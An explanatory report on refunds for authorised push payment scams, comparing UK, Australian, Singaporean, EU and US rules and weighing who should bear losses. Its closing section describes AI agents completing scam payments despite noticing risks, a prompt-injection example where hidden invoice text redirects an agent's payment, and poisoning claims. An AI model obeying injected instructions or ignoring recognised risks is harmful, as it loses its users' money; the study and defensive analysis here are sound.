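Most victims whose claims qualify now get their money back. Firms had refunded £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying scams, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) (2026). They rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care by the customer. But 31% of the roughly 438,000 claims fell outside the rules.

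The consultancy Frontier Economics, which evaluated the policy's first year for the regulator, estimated that British policies on these scams had reduced losses by £73 million a year and cases by about 35,000, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026). The share of losses refunded, including losses the rules didn't cover, rose from 54% to 65%. Firms with the worst fraud records improved the most, which suggests that having to pay refunds gave them a reason to improve.

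Yet UK Finance's figures show scam losses rising. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that authorised fraud cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. (The total refunded is the same figure by coincidence.) Part of the disagreement comes from timing. The PSR explains that Frontier Economics dated each scam by its payment, while UK Finance used the date the firm closed the claim.

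Timing alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. UK Finance also counts payments outside the refund rules, and some scammers may have moved to those. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* accepts that this shift is possible, but concludes that the reduction in fraud probably outweighed both the shift and the costs to firms. The British results are therefore good evidence that refunds help victims, but weaker evidence that they reduce the total amount stolen.

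### Legal duties elsewhere

Jones and colleagues name Australia and Singapore alongside Britain as countries with national frameworks against scams. The European Union has also agreed new payment rules, while American law still concentrates on unauthorised payments. The approaches differ widely in who has to pay:

| Place | Who must act | Who pays the victim | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Banks and other payment firms | The sending and receiving firms, half each | International payments, larger businesses, very careless customers |
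| Australia | Banks, phone companies and digital platforms | Any of these that failed in its duties | Losses that no firm's failure caused, and fraud that deceives no customer |
| Singapore | Banks and phone companies | The bank if it failed in its duties, otherwise the phone company if it did | Payments that victims send themselves, as in investment and romance scams |
| EU, under the new rules | Payment firms and online platforms | The payment firm, if a scammer impersonated it or it lacked proper fraud controls | Many other scams in which the customer authorised the payment |
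| US | Banks and other payment firms | The firm, for unauthorised transfers | Transfers that a scammer persuaded the customer to make |

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires firms in sectors that the government designates to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. Fines for serious failures can exceed A$50 million. Victims have no automatic right to a refund. They have to show that a firm failed in its duties, which is hard without seeing the firm's records.

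Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which took effect in December 2024, is more specific. For example, banks must alert customers to outgoing payments, and phone companies must block texts that contain known phishing links. If both met all their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework covers only phishing in which a fake website or message obtains the victim's login details. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have also been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who refuse to believe they are being scammed.

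European negotiators agreed on the new EU rules in November 2025, with a transition period that lasts until at least 2027. If a scammer pretends to be a customer's bank, the bank will normally have to refund the customer. An online platform will have to repay the bank if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it.

In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E requires banks to refund most unauthorised electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. It usually covers people when a scammer uses their password to take money, but usually not when they are tricked into sending the money themselves. A 2024 bill, the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, would have extended refunds to these victims and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks, but Congress did not pass it before the end of its term.

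### Who should pay

The main argument for making banks refund scam victims is that banks control the final payment and can often stop it. Banks also see many scams and can learn from them, while a customer meets a convincing one perhaps once in several years. Refunds also spread the loss across millions of customers, when it could ruin a single household.

Frontier Economics found no significant evidence for the objection that people take less care when they expect a refund, according to A&O Shearman. That seems plausible, because many victims believe they are making a real investment or helping someone they love, so they don't expect to need a refund. A better objection to refunds is that banks may respond by delaying many honest payments, because their software produces so many false alarms.

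Splitting the cost can also weaken the incentive to prevent scams. Suppose a control costs a bank £10 million and would prevent £15 million in losses. If the bank had to pay every refund in full, installing the control would save it £5 million overall. If it paid only half, it would save £7.5 million in refunds and lose £2.5 million overall, so it might not install the control. Under Singapore's system, a bank that has completed its list of duties pays nothing, so it gains nothing from doing more.

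Banks argue that technology companies should contribute to the cost of scams. About two-thirds of authorised push payment scams begin on technology platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026), and UK Finance says these companies profit from the fraud. Banks would save money if others contributed, but the PSR also wants technology and phone companies to do more and has promised to publish figures on which platforms scammers use.

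The two-thirds figure doesn't show that platforms could have prevented that share of the scams. A platform can see an advertisement but usually not the payment, and it may have no way of knowing that a shop never ships its goods. If it had to pay for every scam that started with an advertisement, it might reject small, honest advertisers along with the dishonest ones. Phone companies know even less, since they don't normally listen to calls. Making a platform pay is much easier to justify when it has left up a scam that somebody reported, as the EU's rules provide, because by then it has the information and the power to act.

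### Scams aimed at AI

Some scammers no longer need to deceive a person directly, because AI tools recommend their websites. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand, went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner took down its website. Scammers set up copies, and by June ChatGPT was including some of them in its answers to shoppers, according to RUSI. An official British warning, National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, says AI recommendations were sending such sites hundreds of visitors a day.

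National Trading Standards blames "poisoning", in which criminals plant documents in the data that companies use to train their models. The research it cites shows that poisoning is possible, but not that anyone did it here. A simpler explanation is that the chatbot searched the web for the shop and found the copies because the real site was gone.

The risk is greater when an AI agent can also make payments. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 scam websites and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental. The agents completed the harmful action in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that involved payments, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The six models were mostly cheaper ones. Nobody tested people on the same sites, so it's unclear whether a person would have done better.

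The agents often failed to act on risks they had noticed. When the researchers directly asked whether a site was a scam, the agents recognized 97% of the scams. Yet in 45% of the cases where an agent fell for a scam, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Agents that had expressed concern usually justified continuing by saying that the user had asked for the task. When the request included a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams, the failure rate of three models fell by 24 percentage points. Their completion rate on honest sites also fell, by 3 percentage points.

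Agents can also overpay without visiting a fake shop. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), agents bought data from simulated sellers. Nine of the 12 models fell for a seller's trap at least once, mostly by paying twice or paying more than the list price. Three of the 12 handled 79 of the 80 payment tasks without a payment or budget error, so the choice of model matters a lot.

If an AI agent pays a scammer, the law may not specify who bears the loss. RUSI gives the example of a very small business whose AI agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A scammer emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, a trick known as prompt injection. The agent pays the scammer, and the owner never sees the instruction or approves this particular payment.

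The owner might first claim that the payment was unauthorised. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, though the payer can consent in advance. The bank can say that the owner gave the agent power to pay invoices and the agent used it. The owner can answer that permission to pay a supplier doesn't extend to paying a thief. The rules don't settle how far the consent extends, and a business that lets its agent choose whom to pay has a weaker case than one that limits it to known suppliers with verified bank details.

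The owner could instead claim a refund for authorised push payment fraud. The business is small enough to qualify, and the sum is well below the limit. But the rules require the scammer to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and here the scammer deceived software. The owner could argue that deceiving the agent amounts to deceiving the business that relies on it, as tricking an employee would. The bank could reply that no person believed anything false about the payment when it went through. The owner may therefore get neither kind of refund, if the payment counts as authorised but deceiving the agent doesn't count as deceiving a consumer.

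Payment Expert's *Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025) argues that American and European payment rules, like British law, were not designed for AI agents. Lawmakers could treat deceiving a customer's agent as deceiving the customer, but they would also have to decide what happens when the customer gave an unreliable agent too much freedom, or when the company that built it ignored a known weakness.

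In the meantime, the business can apply the same precaution to its agent as to an employee. Payment software outside the agent's control can limit it to paying bank accounts that a person has verified. Hidden text might still cause the agent to request a change of bank details, but the software would not pay the new account until someone had phoned the supplier on a known number.
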